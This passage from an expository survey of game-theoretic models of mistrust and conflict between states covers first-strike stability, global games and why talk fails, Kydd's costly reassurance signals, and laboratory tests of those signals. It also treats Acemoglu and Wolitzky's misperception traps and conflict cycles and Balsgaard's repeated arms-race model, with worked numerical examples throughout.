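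Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this pattern to reconcile the widely held views that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. For the nuclear case, they assume that, with enough weapons, suffering the first strike is hardly worse than striking at the same time. This is plausible if both sides can retaliate after any attack, but it fails if a first strike could destroy most of the other side's missiles, as Washington feared missiles with several warheads might do. Peace therefore depends on whether the weapons would survive an attack, and a larger arsenal does not always survive better.

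Defences can also undermine peace. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2009), Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that if only one side acquires them, the other is less able to retaliate, which strengthens the owner's predatory motive. But defences also reduce what their owner would lose in a surprise attack, which weakens its preemptive motive. Under strategic risk, the net effect depends on the sizes of these two changes.

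### Unequal arsenals

When the two sides differ, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition for peace under strategic risk compares products:

(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) > l₁l₂,

where neither g is above 1. This is the same as requiring the two sides' trust thresholds to add up to more than 1. In the game of mistrust, the more easily frightened side decided the outcome for both. Here one side's safety can make up for the other's vulnerability, because a safe government has little reason to strike first and its neighbour knows this. A landlocked state with a threshold of 0.20 can keep the peace with an island whose threshold is 0.85, but not with one whose threshold is 0.50.

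Inequality can therefore make peace easier. Suppose two equal groups have g = 0.5 and l = 2, so that their thresholds add up to only 0.40. One group then becomes much stronger. Its g rises to 0.8, but its l falls to 0.3 because it has little to fear from a surprise attack. The weaker group would lose badly whoever struck first, so its g falls to 0.1 and its l to 0.2. The thresholds are now 0.40 and 0.82, and peace is possible. Without strategic risk, inequality would only make peace harder, by raising the stronger group's g.

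However, if the weaker group had so few weapons that the stronger group's g rose above 1, the stronger group would attack out of greed. The weaker group has to be able to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, even though it could not win.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's conclusion applies best to a superiority that nobody expects to change soon, because they take the size of each arsenal as given. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish a preemptive war, which a state starts to forestall an immediate attack, from a preventive war, which it starts to stop the balance of power from shifting against it. The groups in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model have no preventive motive, but the leader in the first-strike experiment by Abbink and colleagues may have had one, since the lead could be lost in the next round. This may explain why the experiment seems to contradict Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result.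 Strikes became more common when one player started half a rocket ahead, and Abbink and colleagues conclude that a balance of power helps keep the peace.

Without strategic risk, a promise to send peacekeepers only after fighting has begun encourages war, because it cuts short the fighting that would otherwise deter an attacker. With strategic risk, the promise also limits what the victim of a surprise attack would lose, so both sides have less reason to strike first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that this second effect always outweighs the first if victims keep falling further behind as the war goes on. If victims can recover and retaliate, only a promise of early intervention helps.

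### Certain of peace and still hostile

In the model by Acharya and Ramsay, the two governments are unsure whether attack has the advantage. If it does, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A number represents the balance between attack and defense, and attack has the advantage when that number is zero or below. In one version, one government measures the balance exactly and the other has an error of up to one point. Each then thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within a point of its own.

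A government whose estimate is below −1 knows that attack has the advantage, so it is hostile. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, any other government must be at least 80% sure that its rival will show restraint before it does so itself.

| Step | What a government must be 80% sure of | Lowest estimate at which this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rival's estimate is above −1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | The rival's estimate is above −0.4 | 0.2 |
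| 3 | The rival's estimate is above 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first step, a government with an estimate of −0.4 thinks its rival's estimate is between −1.4 and 0.6. A fifth of that range is below −1, where the rival is sure to be hostile, so any government with an estimate below −0.4 is hostile too. In the second step, a government has to worry about rivals with estimates below −0.4, which are hostile because they are not sure enough that its own estimate is above −1. This rules out restraint below 0.2. In the third step, it has to worry about rivals with estimates below 0.2, which are hostile because they doubt that it trusts them enough to show restraint. This rules out restraint below 0.8.

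Each further step raises the line by 0.6, without limit. A government with an estimate of 10.5 is certain that both sides prefer mutual restraint, certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on through ten layers of belief. It is still hostile, because the line reaches 11 after 20 steps. In the only equilibrium, every government is hostile whatever its estimate, even if the largest error is a thousandth of a point.

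The steps go upwards only because the trust threshold is below 0.50. If 1 − g is greater than l, a government at the line can tolerate even odds of hostility, and the argument no longer works. Acharya and Ramsay work out a case equivalent to g = 0 and l = 0.5 in a version where both governments' measurements contain errors. They find that peace is possible whenever both estimates are above about 2.15 times the largest error.

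The First World War, Acharya and Ramsay's example, is a doubtful fit. The leaders' faith in the offensive would alone have made them afraid to wait, and Baliga and Sjöström mention the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted to expand. Neither explanation requires a government to be unsure what its opponent thought it believed. A clearer case would be two governments that went to war even though each privately knew the defence was stronger.

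### Why talk fails

Acharya and Ramsay show why governments that doubt what the other has seen may not be able to solve the problem by telling each other. Suppose that some message did persuade governments to show restraint, and consider a government at the lowest estimate at which any would ever do so. A rival with a slightly lower estimate will attack. It would get g by attacking a restrained government and 0 by attacking a hostile one, so if g is above 0, it sends whichever message produces restraint. The message therefore can't reassure the government at the lowest estimate, and that government attacks too.

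They prove this for three kinds of talk:

- In a version with separate, numbered states of the world, where a government sometimes sees a number one too high, talk of any kind fails.
- When estimates can take any value, talk fails if only one side can speak and it has a limited number of messages.
- If both sides can speak but each has only two messages, talk fails when 1 − g is small enough.

Their proof of the last result requires a trust threshold below 0.125, so it doesn't cover a threshold of 0.20. They don't know how far the result extends, and they leave open whether a richer exchange could work.

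Saying "hawk" or "dove" helped in the arms-race game because the leaders' different costs gave them reasons to send different messages. Here the governments differ only in what they have seen, and one that has seen a slightly worse number has an incentive to send the same message as one that has seen a better number.

Talk can succeed if g is below 0. An attacker then does better against an enemy that is also attacking, so a government that means to attack would prefer a hostile rival and has no reason to lie. Acharya and Ramsay find this hard to imagine between states. They suspect that costly signals would often work where talk fails.

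### How much depends on what each side knows

These results hold only if both sides rely mainly on private information. If they also share a public report, each has a better idea of what the other believes, and peace can become possible again. Under Morris and Shin's condition for the investment game, a public report with a standard error of 0.17 or less can bring back both equilibria when the standard error of each private estimate is 0.1. If the private error is only 0.01, the report's error can be as large as 0.05. A report can therefore matter even when its standard error is five times that of the private estimates, because each side knows that the other has read it.

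This is a serious limit on the model as an account of governments, which share newspapers, treaties and the memory of past wars. Much public information also comes from the players' own behaviour. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list this among recent criticisms. For example, everyone can infer what others think from market prices, and this can restore several equilibria. They also raise the problem that we may not know what the private signals correspond to in real life.

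Risk dominance is also not always the right test. Acharya and Ramsay show that whether peace holds depends on how likely a government thinks it is that its rival has seen something worse. That probability is one half in the versions that treat every state of the world as equally likely beforehand. But if very favourable balances are rare, a government with a very favourable estimate should suspect that the estimate is partly luck and that its rival's is probably lower. Peace can then fail even when restraint is risk-dominant.

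The theory becomes less definite when players have more options, such as moderate armament. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that tiny errors still select a single outcome with any number of players and actions, provided that each player wants to do more of an action when others do more of it. But which outcome they select may depend on fine details of the errors, which nobody is likely to know for two governments' intelligence services.

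### Whether people reason this way

No cabinet follows a chain of beliefs through 20 steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them. Morris and Shin offer a shortcut that gives the same answer in simple games. A player assumes that the other side is equally likely to take either action and chooses the best response. A cautious official might think this way without any theory. But the assumption would be odd for a government with good evidence of its rival's restraint, which is the case in which the theory's prediction is most surprising.

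Laboratory evidence goes against that prediction. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the precision of players' private signals. As the signals became very precise, players came close to the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one. More precise signals also moved players' cut-offs in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino suggest that players' feelings about how the other player would act distorted their sense of the risk.

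Others read the evidence more favourably. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for this way of selecting an equilibrium as strong, citing two earlier studies. In the experiment in *Sunspots in Global Games*, players could also obtain an announcement that had nothing to do with their payoffs. Most groups ended up playing as the theory predicts, but about a third came to coordinate on the announcement instead. Players overestimated how many others followed it by about 100% on average.

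A later experiment, reported in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), found that people relied too heavily on their private information when their payoff depended on someone else's choice, but not when they made the same kind of decision alone. If officials do the same, a government with a reassuring private estimate may give too little thought to the possibility that its rival has seen something worse, and so be more willing to show restraint than the theory predicts. A government with an alarming estimate could make the same mistake and attack when a fully rational one would have held back.

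## Reassurance by costly signals

Talk fails in Acharya and Ramsay's game because a government that plans to attack loses nothing by sounding peaceful. An action can be more convincing if a greedy type would lose more than it gained by taking it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such costly signals are available and applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War. His central result is that security seekers can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than greedy types are.

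In the two-round game Yoder and Haynes describe, each side chooses between restraint and hostility, sees what the other did, revises its mistrust and chooses again. The payoffs follow the same pattern in both rounds, but the first round can matter more or less than the second. For example, two governments might pull their troops back from one disputed valley before they deal with the rest of the border.

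### How large the first step should be

Let a be the first round's share of the total stakes, so that first-round payoffs are multiplied by a and second-round payoffs by 1 − a. Suppose security seekers show restraint in the first round and greedy types do not. The first round then reveals everybody's type. In the second round, two security seekers keep the peace, and all other pairs are hostile and get 0.

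A security seeker that shows restraint gets 1 over the two rounds from a peaceful opponent and loses al to a greedy one. If it is hostile, it gets ag from a peaceful opponent, which then takes it for a greedy type and stops cooperating. It therefore shows restraint if

(1 − m) − mal ≥ (1 − m)ag,

or

(1 − m)(1 − ag) ≥ mal.

With m = 0.4, g = 0.5 and l = 2, this becomes 0.6 − 0.3a ≥ 0.8a, so a can be as high as about 0.55. In the one-shot game, the same government would arm, because its mistrust is twice the threshold of 0.20. Now it risks only part of the stakes, and if the opponent is peaceful, it gets peace in both rounds.

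The step also has to be large enough that a greedy type won't copy it. Suppose a greedy type gets 0.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from exploiting its opponent and −2 if its opponent exploits it. It could show restraint in the first round and exploit a trusting opponent in the second, which is worth

0.6 × (0.5a + 1 − a) − 0.4 × 2a = 0.6 − 1.1a.

Hostility in the first round is worth 0.6a. The greedy type therefore declines to imitate if a is at least 0.6/1.7, or about 0.35.

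Any first step that carries between 35% and 55% of the stakes separates the two types and makes peace possible at twice the mistrust that the one-shot game allows. With a step of 40%, a security seeker expects 0.28 from restraint and 0.12 from hostility, while a greedy type expects 0.16 from imitating restraint and 0.24 from hostility. Restraint is still risky because four in ten opponents are greedy, and a security seeker who meets one loses 0.8. Security seekers do best with the smallest step that greedy types won't copy, because a larger one only increases this loss.

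| Mistrust (m) | Smallest step a greedy type won't copy | Largest step a security seeker will take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.9 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Kydd's game has similar regions. When mistrust is high, nobody takes a first step that is too large, and greedy types sometimes take one that is too small. If they all took it, restraint wouldn't distinguish the types, and security seekers would refuse to trust anyone in the second round. When mistrust is low and the first step is small, both types take it, and the greedy ones exploit their opponents later. As in the one-shot game, mutual hostility throughout is also an equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting it aside, partly because restraint in the first round can help two peaceful sides coordinate in the second.

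In this example, the window never closes completely. Showing restraint carries the same risk, mal, for both types. But if the opponent turns out to be peaceful, a security seeker gains 1 − 0.5a from choosing restraint over hostility, while a greedy type gains only 1 − 1.5a. There is therefore always some step that is worth the risk for a security seeker but not for a greedy type. In his 2005 book, Kydd concluded that security seekers can find a suitable set of signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

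This depends on the condition in his central result. Suppose security seekers are more vulnerable than greedy states, perhaps because they have kept smaller armies, and would lose 4 instead of 2 if exploited. At a mistrust of 0.4, they will take a first step of at most 32% of the stakes. Greedy states will copy any step below 35%, so no step that security seekers are willing to take can distinguish them from greedy states.

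### Safe enough to send and cheap enough to fake

Offensive realists such as Sebastian Rosato doubt that reassuring signals exist in practice. If a state is afraid of its rival, a gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to make. If the state is secure enough to make the gesture, a greedy state could make it too and wait for a better chance to attack. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem".

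The objection fails as a claim about what is logically possible whenever Kydd's condition holds. A security seeker and a greedy type facing the same danger have different reasons to accept it, so a signal can be safe enough for the security seeker to send but not worth sending for the greedy type.

In practice, the rivals that most need reassurance are the least likely to find the right first step, because the margin for error shrinks as mistrust grows. At a mistrust of 0.4, a government that aims for a step of 45% can misjudge the stakes by more than nine percentage points in either direction and still send a useful signal. At a mistrust of 0.9, its step has to fall within a range less than a third of a percentage point wide. No government can measure the importance of a troop withdrawal that precisely, and its rival would have to measure it the same way.

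Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance models also make signalling look easier than it is, partly because they usually leave out shifts in power. A greedy state that is growing stronger has an extra reason to cooperate for now, because provoking its rivals early could endanger its future gains. If waiting makes exploitation in the second round two and a half times as valuable, then at a mistrust of 0.4 the greedy state will copy any first step below 58% of the stakes, and a security seeker will not risk that much. Yoder thinks this helps to explain why American observers in the early 2000s could not tell what China wanted. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, but a China that meant to overturn them later would have had good reason to do the same.

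Many reassuring actions also hurt honest states. A country that cuts its army becomes more exposed to third parties as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. If this lowers each type's payoff by 0.3, the window at a mistrust of 0.4 runs from 18% to 27%, half its former width. A loss that falls equally on both types makes the right step harder to find, but the window doesn't disappear until the loss reaches 0.6, when neither type would take even the smallest step.

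Buying visibly defensive weapons can be a cheaper way for a state to signal that it is not greedy. But where these are also the most efficient weapons to buy, many greedy states will buy them too, so buying them is only weak evidence of a state's motives.

Yoder contrasts reassurance with threats. A leader who publicly promises to fight over a territory will look weak if he backs down, but the promise does him no harm if he intends to fight. Promises of restraint rarely work this way, because voters who favour a hard line won't punish a leader for breaking such a promise. It may also be unclear what a cooperative act is about. A state can make concessions on matters its rival cares little about, and blame its hostile acts on disputes that don't concern the rival.

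Yoder concludes that reassurance is generally harder than showing a willingness to fight, not that it is impossible. His point about rising powers is the most damaging to Kydd's argument, because it implies that costly signals can fail to reassure at moderate levels of mistrust.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people could use the window. They recruited 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. For each play of the game, they paired the participants at random and assigned each a type. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was greedy, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. They earned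 50 cents for a correct guess.

In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 from mutual restraint, 67 cents from exploiting its partner, 33 cents from mutual hostility and nothing if its partner exploited it. On the standard scale, g and l are therefore both 0.5. If two thirds of partners are greedy, then by the formulas above, the window runs from 40% to 67% of the total stakes, which means a first round worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. Yoder and Haynes likewise predicted that, among the ratios they tested, the types would separate at 0.8 and 1, greedy players would sometimes imitate security seekers at 0.6 and below, and nobody would show restraint at 2.

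The signals worked in the direction Kydd's model predicts. As the first round became more valuable, restraint fell quickly among greedy players and more slowly among security seekers. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the restrained first moves when the first round was worth 0.2 times as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players noticed this, and showing restraint earned more of their trust when the stakes were higher. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

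But security seekers cooperated far less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and mistrust, the model predicts that every pair of security seekers will reach mutual restraint in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of mistrust, the highest rate of mutual restraint at any stakes was just over 40%. Even when only a third of players were greedy, the highest rate was 54%. When two thirds were greedy, between 60% and 80% of pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

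Yoder and Haynes also asked which first move would have been better for a security seeker, given how the other participants actually played. Where restraint was better, security seekers still chose hostility 43.4% of the time. For example, when a third of players were greedy and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, restraint earned 91 cents on average and hostility earned 65 cents.

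Some of these players may simply have disliked risk, but they also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner show restraint, security seekers who had been hostile raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had shown restraint. The hostile players guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the restrained players. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that offensive realism may describe their behaviour even though it fails as a theory of rational choice. However, the players stated these beliefs after making their first move, so some may have become pessimistic to justify it.

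Higher initial mistrust also made cooperation between security seekers less common. Yoder and Haynes treat this as evidence against Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible at any level of mistrust, but they acknowledge that his model has a narrower window when mistrust is high. Slightly overcautious players will miss a narrow window more often than a wide one.

Experiments with ordinary prisoner's dilemmas support the idea of a modest first step. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2005) had people play the game twice with fixed total stakes and found that it was best to save most of the stakes for the second play. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let players divide the stakes themselves. The researchers started from the idea that the second play should matter more than the first, but not too much more. These experiments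 relied on some people's willingness to cooperate if they think their partner probably will, rather than assigning types as Yoder and Haynes did.

### How reciprocity can hide a rival's type

A greedy type in Kydd's game imitates a cooperative type because restraint in the first round earns it trust in the second. Rewarding cooperation more reliably therefore makes imitation more tempting. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (Haynes and Yoder 2024) shows that governments that answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility can, as a result, encourage good behaviour at the expense of building trust. The usual view is that such a policy does both.

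Suppose 40 of a government's 100 possible rivals are greedy. If the government reciprocates strictly, all 60 peaceful rivals cooperate, and so do 30 of the greedy ones, because hostility would bring immediate retaliation. If its behaviour depends less on what the rival does, only 10 greedy rivals cooperate.

| Policy | Rivals that cooperate | Mistrust after cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocity | 90 | 0.33 |
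| Looser reciprocity | 70 | 0.14 |

Strict reciprocity gets 20 more rivals to cooperate, but with a trust threshold of 0.20 the government still can't trust any of them with something more important. Looser reciprocity lets it trust the rivals that cooperate, but the government has to tolerate more hostility from the rest.

The better policy depends on the decisions a government expects to face. It may not care why its rival cooperates if it expects only a series of similar, minor dealings, but it needs to know if it will soon have to decide whether to accept a large shift in power. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the choice with British foreign policy before the First World War and draw lessons from it for US-China relations.

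### Reassurance through domestic policy

The signals discussed so far are risky because the harm they can do to the sender depends on how the rival responds. Some domestic policies carry much less of this risk. Freeing political prisoners or reforming the economy has mostly the same benefits and drawbacks for a government whatever foreign governments do. If a greedy government would dislike such a policy, adopting it can reassure a rival even when withdrawing troops would be too dangerous.

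Such a policy also doesn't need to be an exact size. A security seeker that wants a reform for its own sake has no reason to keep it small, and a larger reform is harder for a greedy government to fake. Faking is also less rewarding when mistrust is high. If nine in ten rivals are greedy, a greedy government can exploit only one in ten, so it won't fake a reform that would sacrifice more than a tenth of the stakes.

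Domestic policy, however, is only loosely connected with foreign aims. Suppose that 60% of security seekers and 20% of greedy governments want a particular reform. Seeing the reform then lowers a rival's mistrust from 0.4 to 0.18, which is just low enough for peace in the one-shot game. If mistrust starts at 0.9, it falls only to 0.75. But if both sides carry out such reforms, the window for a first international step shifts from 5.1–5.4% of the stakes to 13–15%, becoming about seven times as wide. Domestic reforms can therefore make arms control possible even if they don't create enough trust on their own.

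Illiberal policies can also reassure. In May 1961, army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew South Korea's elected government. Park had once had Communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was still a Communist agent. Washington held back its support while the new government suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms. By October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, was reporting that the regime "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House later that year. The authoritarian crackdown gave American officials the evidence they were looking for that South Korea would stay on their side in the Cold War.

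Park appears to have wanted most of these policies anyway, so they were safe for him to adopt. But he also wanted American support, so a less sincere anti-Communist in his position would have had a reason to adopt them too.

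## Misread actions and lasting conflict

The reassurance games assume that each side sees exactly what the other has done. But when a government pulls troops back from a border, its neighbour may think they are regrouping for an attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add this error to the game of mistrust by giving a peaceful act a probability π of looking hostile. They suspect that π is higher between groups with little shared history or culture, in covert and cyber operations, and where the media are unfree or fragmented. For simplicity, they assume that nobody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one.

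### The risk of moving first

Suppose North moves first and South responds to what it thinks North did. As in the version without errors, a peaceful South shows restraint if North's move looks peaceful. But if the move looks hostile, South may now have misread it.

With m = 0.1 and π = 0.05, 100 of every 1,000 possible Norths are greedy, and South sees hostility from all of them. The other 900 show restraint, but South misreads 45 of them as hostile. After a hostile reading, South's mistrust is therefore 100/145, or 0.69, far above the trust threshold of 0.20, so South responds with hostility.

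A peaceful North has to allow for this. If it shows restraint, a peaceful South gives it 1 with probability 1 − π and costs it l with probability π, while a greedy South always costs it l. If it is hostile, South is hostile too, and North gets 0. Restraint is worthwhile if

(1 − m)(1 − π − πl) ≥ ml.

With π = 0.05 and l = 2, this becomes 0.85(1 − m) ≥ 2m, so North will risk restraint if its mistrust is no higher than 0.30. The limit is slightly higher, at 1/3, when South never makes mistakes.

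Taking turns makes peace easier only if mistakes are fairly rare. When π reaches one in six, the first mover's limit falls to 0.20, the same as when both sides move at once. Once π is above about 0.26, North won't risk restraint even at a mistrust of 0.1. But if π is above about 0.44, a hostile reading is such weak evidence that South's mistrust stays below 0.20. South can then ignore what it sees, and peace becomes possible again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon with emphasizing that moderately unreliable information can be worse than very unreliable information.

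### How one mistake can cause permanent conflict

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, the two sides take turns moving first. Their types never change, and each side cares only about its payoff in the current round. Each side sees the other's first moves, with some error, but not its responses. In the version where only the side that misreads an act knows how it looked, two security seekers can get stuck in conflict.

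| Round | First mover | What happens | Effect on mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North shows restraint, but South sees hostility | South's rises from 0.10 to 0.69 |
| 2 | South | South is hostile | North's rises from 0.10 to 0.53 |
| 3 | North | North is hostile | South's stays at 0.69 |
| 4 | South | South is hostile | North's stays at 0.53 |

North's mistrust rises less than South's because North knows that South may have misread North's actions. Of 1,000 possible Souths, 100 are greedy and 45 are peaceful but misread North in the first round. The other 855 show restraint in the second round, but North misreads about 43 of them. North therefore sees hostility from about 188 Souths, of which 100 are greedy.

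After that, neither side learns anything more. South knows that a peaceful North and a greedy one would both answer hostility with hostility, so it learns nothing from North's hostility in the third round. North learns nothing from South's hostility in the fourth round for the same reason. Both levels of mistrust are above 0.30, so neither side will risk restraint when it moves first, and only restraint could change the other's mind.

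In this example, permanent conflict can start only in the first round. If South reads North's first act correctly, it knows from then on that North is peaceful. North may still misread South in the second round and turn hostile, but South will keep showing restraint when it moves first until North reads it correctly. The chance that two security seekers end up in permanent conflict is therefore 5%, equal to π.

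Neither side in the trap knows that South's mistake started the conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with disputes over who started the violence in Northern Ireland, where, in the words of the historian Richard English, "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

They also cite DellaVigna and colleagues' study of Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio. The nationalist broadcasts were meant for Serbs, but villages within range voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. This supports one step in the argument, that apparent hostility provokes hostility, but it doesn't show that the resulting conflict lasts.

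### When both sides know about the mistake

If North can see how its act looked to South, South's mistrust still rises to 0.69, and South is still hostile in the second round. But North now expects this hostility from a peaceful South as well as a greedy one, so its own mistrust stays at 0.10. North shows restraint again in the third round, and South has a 95% chance of reading it correctly.

Once South reads North's action correctly, it knows that North is peaceful and shows restraint whenever it moves first, until North reads this correctly too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security seekers always reach lasting peace in this version. Later misreadings do no harm, because each side knows the other is peaceful, so any sign of hostility must be an error.

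Permanent conflict therefore requires misunderstanding as well as misperception. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that one of the most important things international organizations can do is help countries recognize each other's misperceptions. Talking may not be enough, since a greedy South could also claim that it was hostile only because it had misread North. Records from a jointly run monitoring station would be more convincing.

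Public evidence matters for deterrence too. Schelling argued that a defender could deter small encroachments by setting a tripwire, a line beyond which it would fight. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that this can work between patient players if both see the same evidence about whether the aggressor has crossed the line. If only the defender sees the evidence, it is tempted to let a violation pass, because the aggressor can't tell that the defender has backed down.

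### Short memories and cycles of conflict

Many conflicts stop and start again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, explain this with a model in which each side is a series of generations with short memories. Each generation knows the date and how the other side's most recent opening move looked, but not how the conflict started.

Suppose both sides have the same payoffs and mistrust as before, and any misreading starts a conflict. As rounds pass, a growing share of peaceful pairs will have had a misreading, so hostility becomes weaker evidence of greed.

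| Rounds in which a mistake could have occurred | Peaceful pairs that have had a mistake | Mistrust after a hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.295 |

After six rounds, mistrust falls just below the first mover's limit (0.298 before rounding). The next first mover therefore shows restraint even if it has just seen hostility. If the other side is peaceful and reads this correctly, peace returns and lasts until the next mistake. The sides then start over every six rounds.

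With a full memory, South could not reason this way, because it would remember that North looked hostile in the first round, before any earlier mistake could have provoked it. A generation that has forgotten this can consider that its own side may have started the conflict.

The cycles continue even if the generations don't know how long the two sides have been interacting, but without a regular timetable. Instead, a generation that sees apparent hostility responds peacefully at random, about 15% of the time with these numbers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that the sides keep making fresh starts if they remember any fixed number of past readings.

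Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902 and again in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1957, hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the two parties to a power-sharing deal. They think this fits their model because the leaders had not become less hawkish. But hard-liners might also make peace because a war has become too damaging, so the deal isn't strong evidence that the leaders had changed their minds about each other.

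### Why rarer mistakes may not reduce conflict

Better intelligence would seem to be an obvious remedy, but it does surprisingly little when memories are short.

| Chance of misreading restraint (π) | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds two security seekers spend in mutual hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 11.7% |
| 1% | 26 | 11.6% |
| 0.1% | 253 | 11.6% |

When mistakes are very rare, a first mover will risk restraint only if no more than about a third of the opponents that look hostile are greedy. If 10 in 100 opponents are greedy, at least 20 of the 90 peaceful ones must also look hostile because of a mistake. When mistakes become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, because it takes longer to reach this number, and the share of time spent in conflict hardly changes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore doubt Kydd's claim that conflicts between security seekers become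 rare as information improves.

Reducing mistrust as well makes a large difference. If π is 1% and only 1% of opponents are greedy, the sides start afresh every three rounds and spend about 1% of rounds in mutual hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore argue that mediators should try to reduce mistrust and misperception together.

The result also depends on short memories. With full memories, security seekers in the example end up in permanent conflict only if South misreads the first act, so cutting π from 5% to 1% makes that outcome a fifth as likely.

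### Whether patient players would escape

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that players care only about the current round, so no player shows restraint just to learn how the other side will respond. The permanent trap depends heavily on this assumption.

In the trap, South has a mistrust of 0.69. If it tries restraint, it expects to lose about 1.1 in that round. But there is a 29% chance that North is peaceful and reads the act correctly, which could restore peace worth 1 in every later round. The attempt is worthwhile if South values about four more rounds of peace. North, with a mistrust of 0.53, has to value only two.

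Even so, patient players may not easily escape conflict, since each might wait for the other to risk restraint. If peaceful states usually did try restraint, continued hostility would be stronger evidence of greed. A patient greedy state might also show restraint to win trust that it could exploit later, as in Kydd's reassurance game.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not formally model forward-looking leaders in their repeated game, leaving that to future research. They suggest that a leader can break a conflict by valuing future peace more than others do, or by choosing gestures that are hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 Rugby World Cup wore the jersey of the South African team, which people had associated with apartheid, and presented the trophy to its Afrikaner captain. In their earlier paper, they report that cycles can continue, in at least one equilibrium, even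 when players care about future members of their own group.

In the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) studies patience in a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game. Two states decide in every round whether to build nuclear weapons, and each has a private cost of arming. In Balsgaard's equilibrium, pacifists never arm, and every other type arms permanently once either state has armed.

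Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gain from arming alone is 0.2, and the loss from being left behind is 0.8. Then 20% of types are greedy and 20% are pacifists. In the one-shot game, half of all types arm. If a payoff in the next round is worth 90% as much as one now, only about 6% arm in the first round of the repeated game.

The other greedy types do not arm because they fear starting an arms race. A greedy state whose cost is 0.15 gains 0.05 in the first round by arming alone, but it then loses 0.15 in every later round unless its rival is a pacifist. Because so few greedy types arm, security seekers have no reason to arm first.

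Pacifists have opposite effects in the two versions of the game.

| Share of pacifists | Types that arm in the one-shot game | Types that arm in the first round of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 33% | 11% |

Having more pacifists means fewer rivals to fear in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game it also makes a greedy state more likely to get away with arming. Balsgaard concludes that a state should not promise unconditionally to forgo nuclear weapons.

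Balsgaard also offers the model to explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. Fear of starting an arms race could explain this, but so could the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics, and we can't tell which mattered most from the number of nuclear states alone.

The states in Balsgaard's model always know whether their rival has armed. If each instead had a 5% chance per round of mistaking restraint for a buildup, and both kept the same strategies, peace would last about ten rounds on average before a permanent arms race began. A more forgiving response would limit the damage from such mistakes, but it would also give greedy states less reason to hold back.

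## Whether rational security seekers end up fighting each other

The models so far prove that two security seekers can end up in conflict without making a mistake, but they don't show how often this happens. Some realists think fear alone explains much of the conflict between states, while others think nearly every war involves at least one state that wants more than security.

Kenneth Waltz, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, held that a state of war exists whether all states lust for power or all seek only their own safety. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers are rational, want above all to survive and can't be certain what others intend. He concludes that they will fear each other, rely on themselves and gather as much power as they can.

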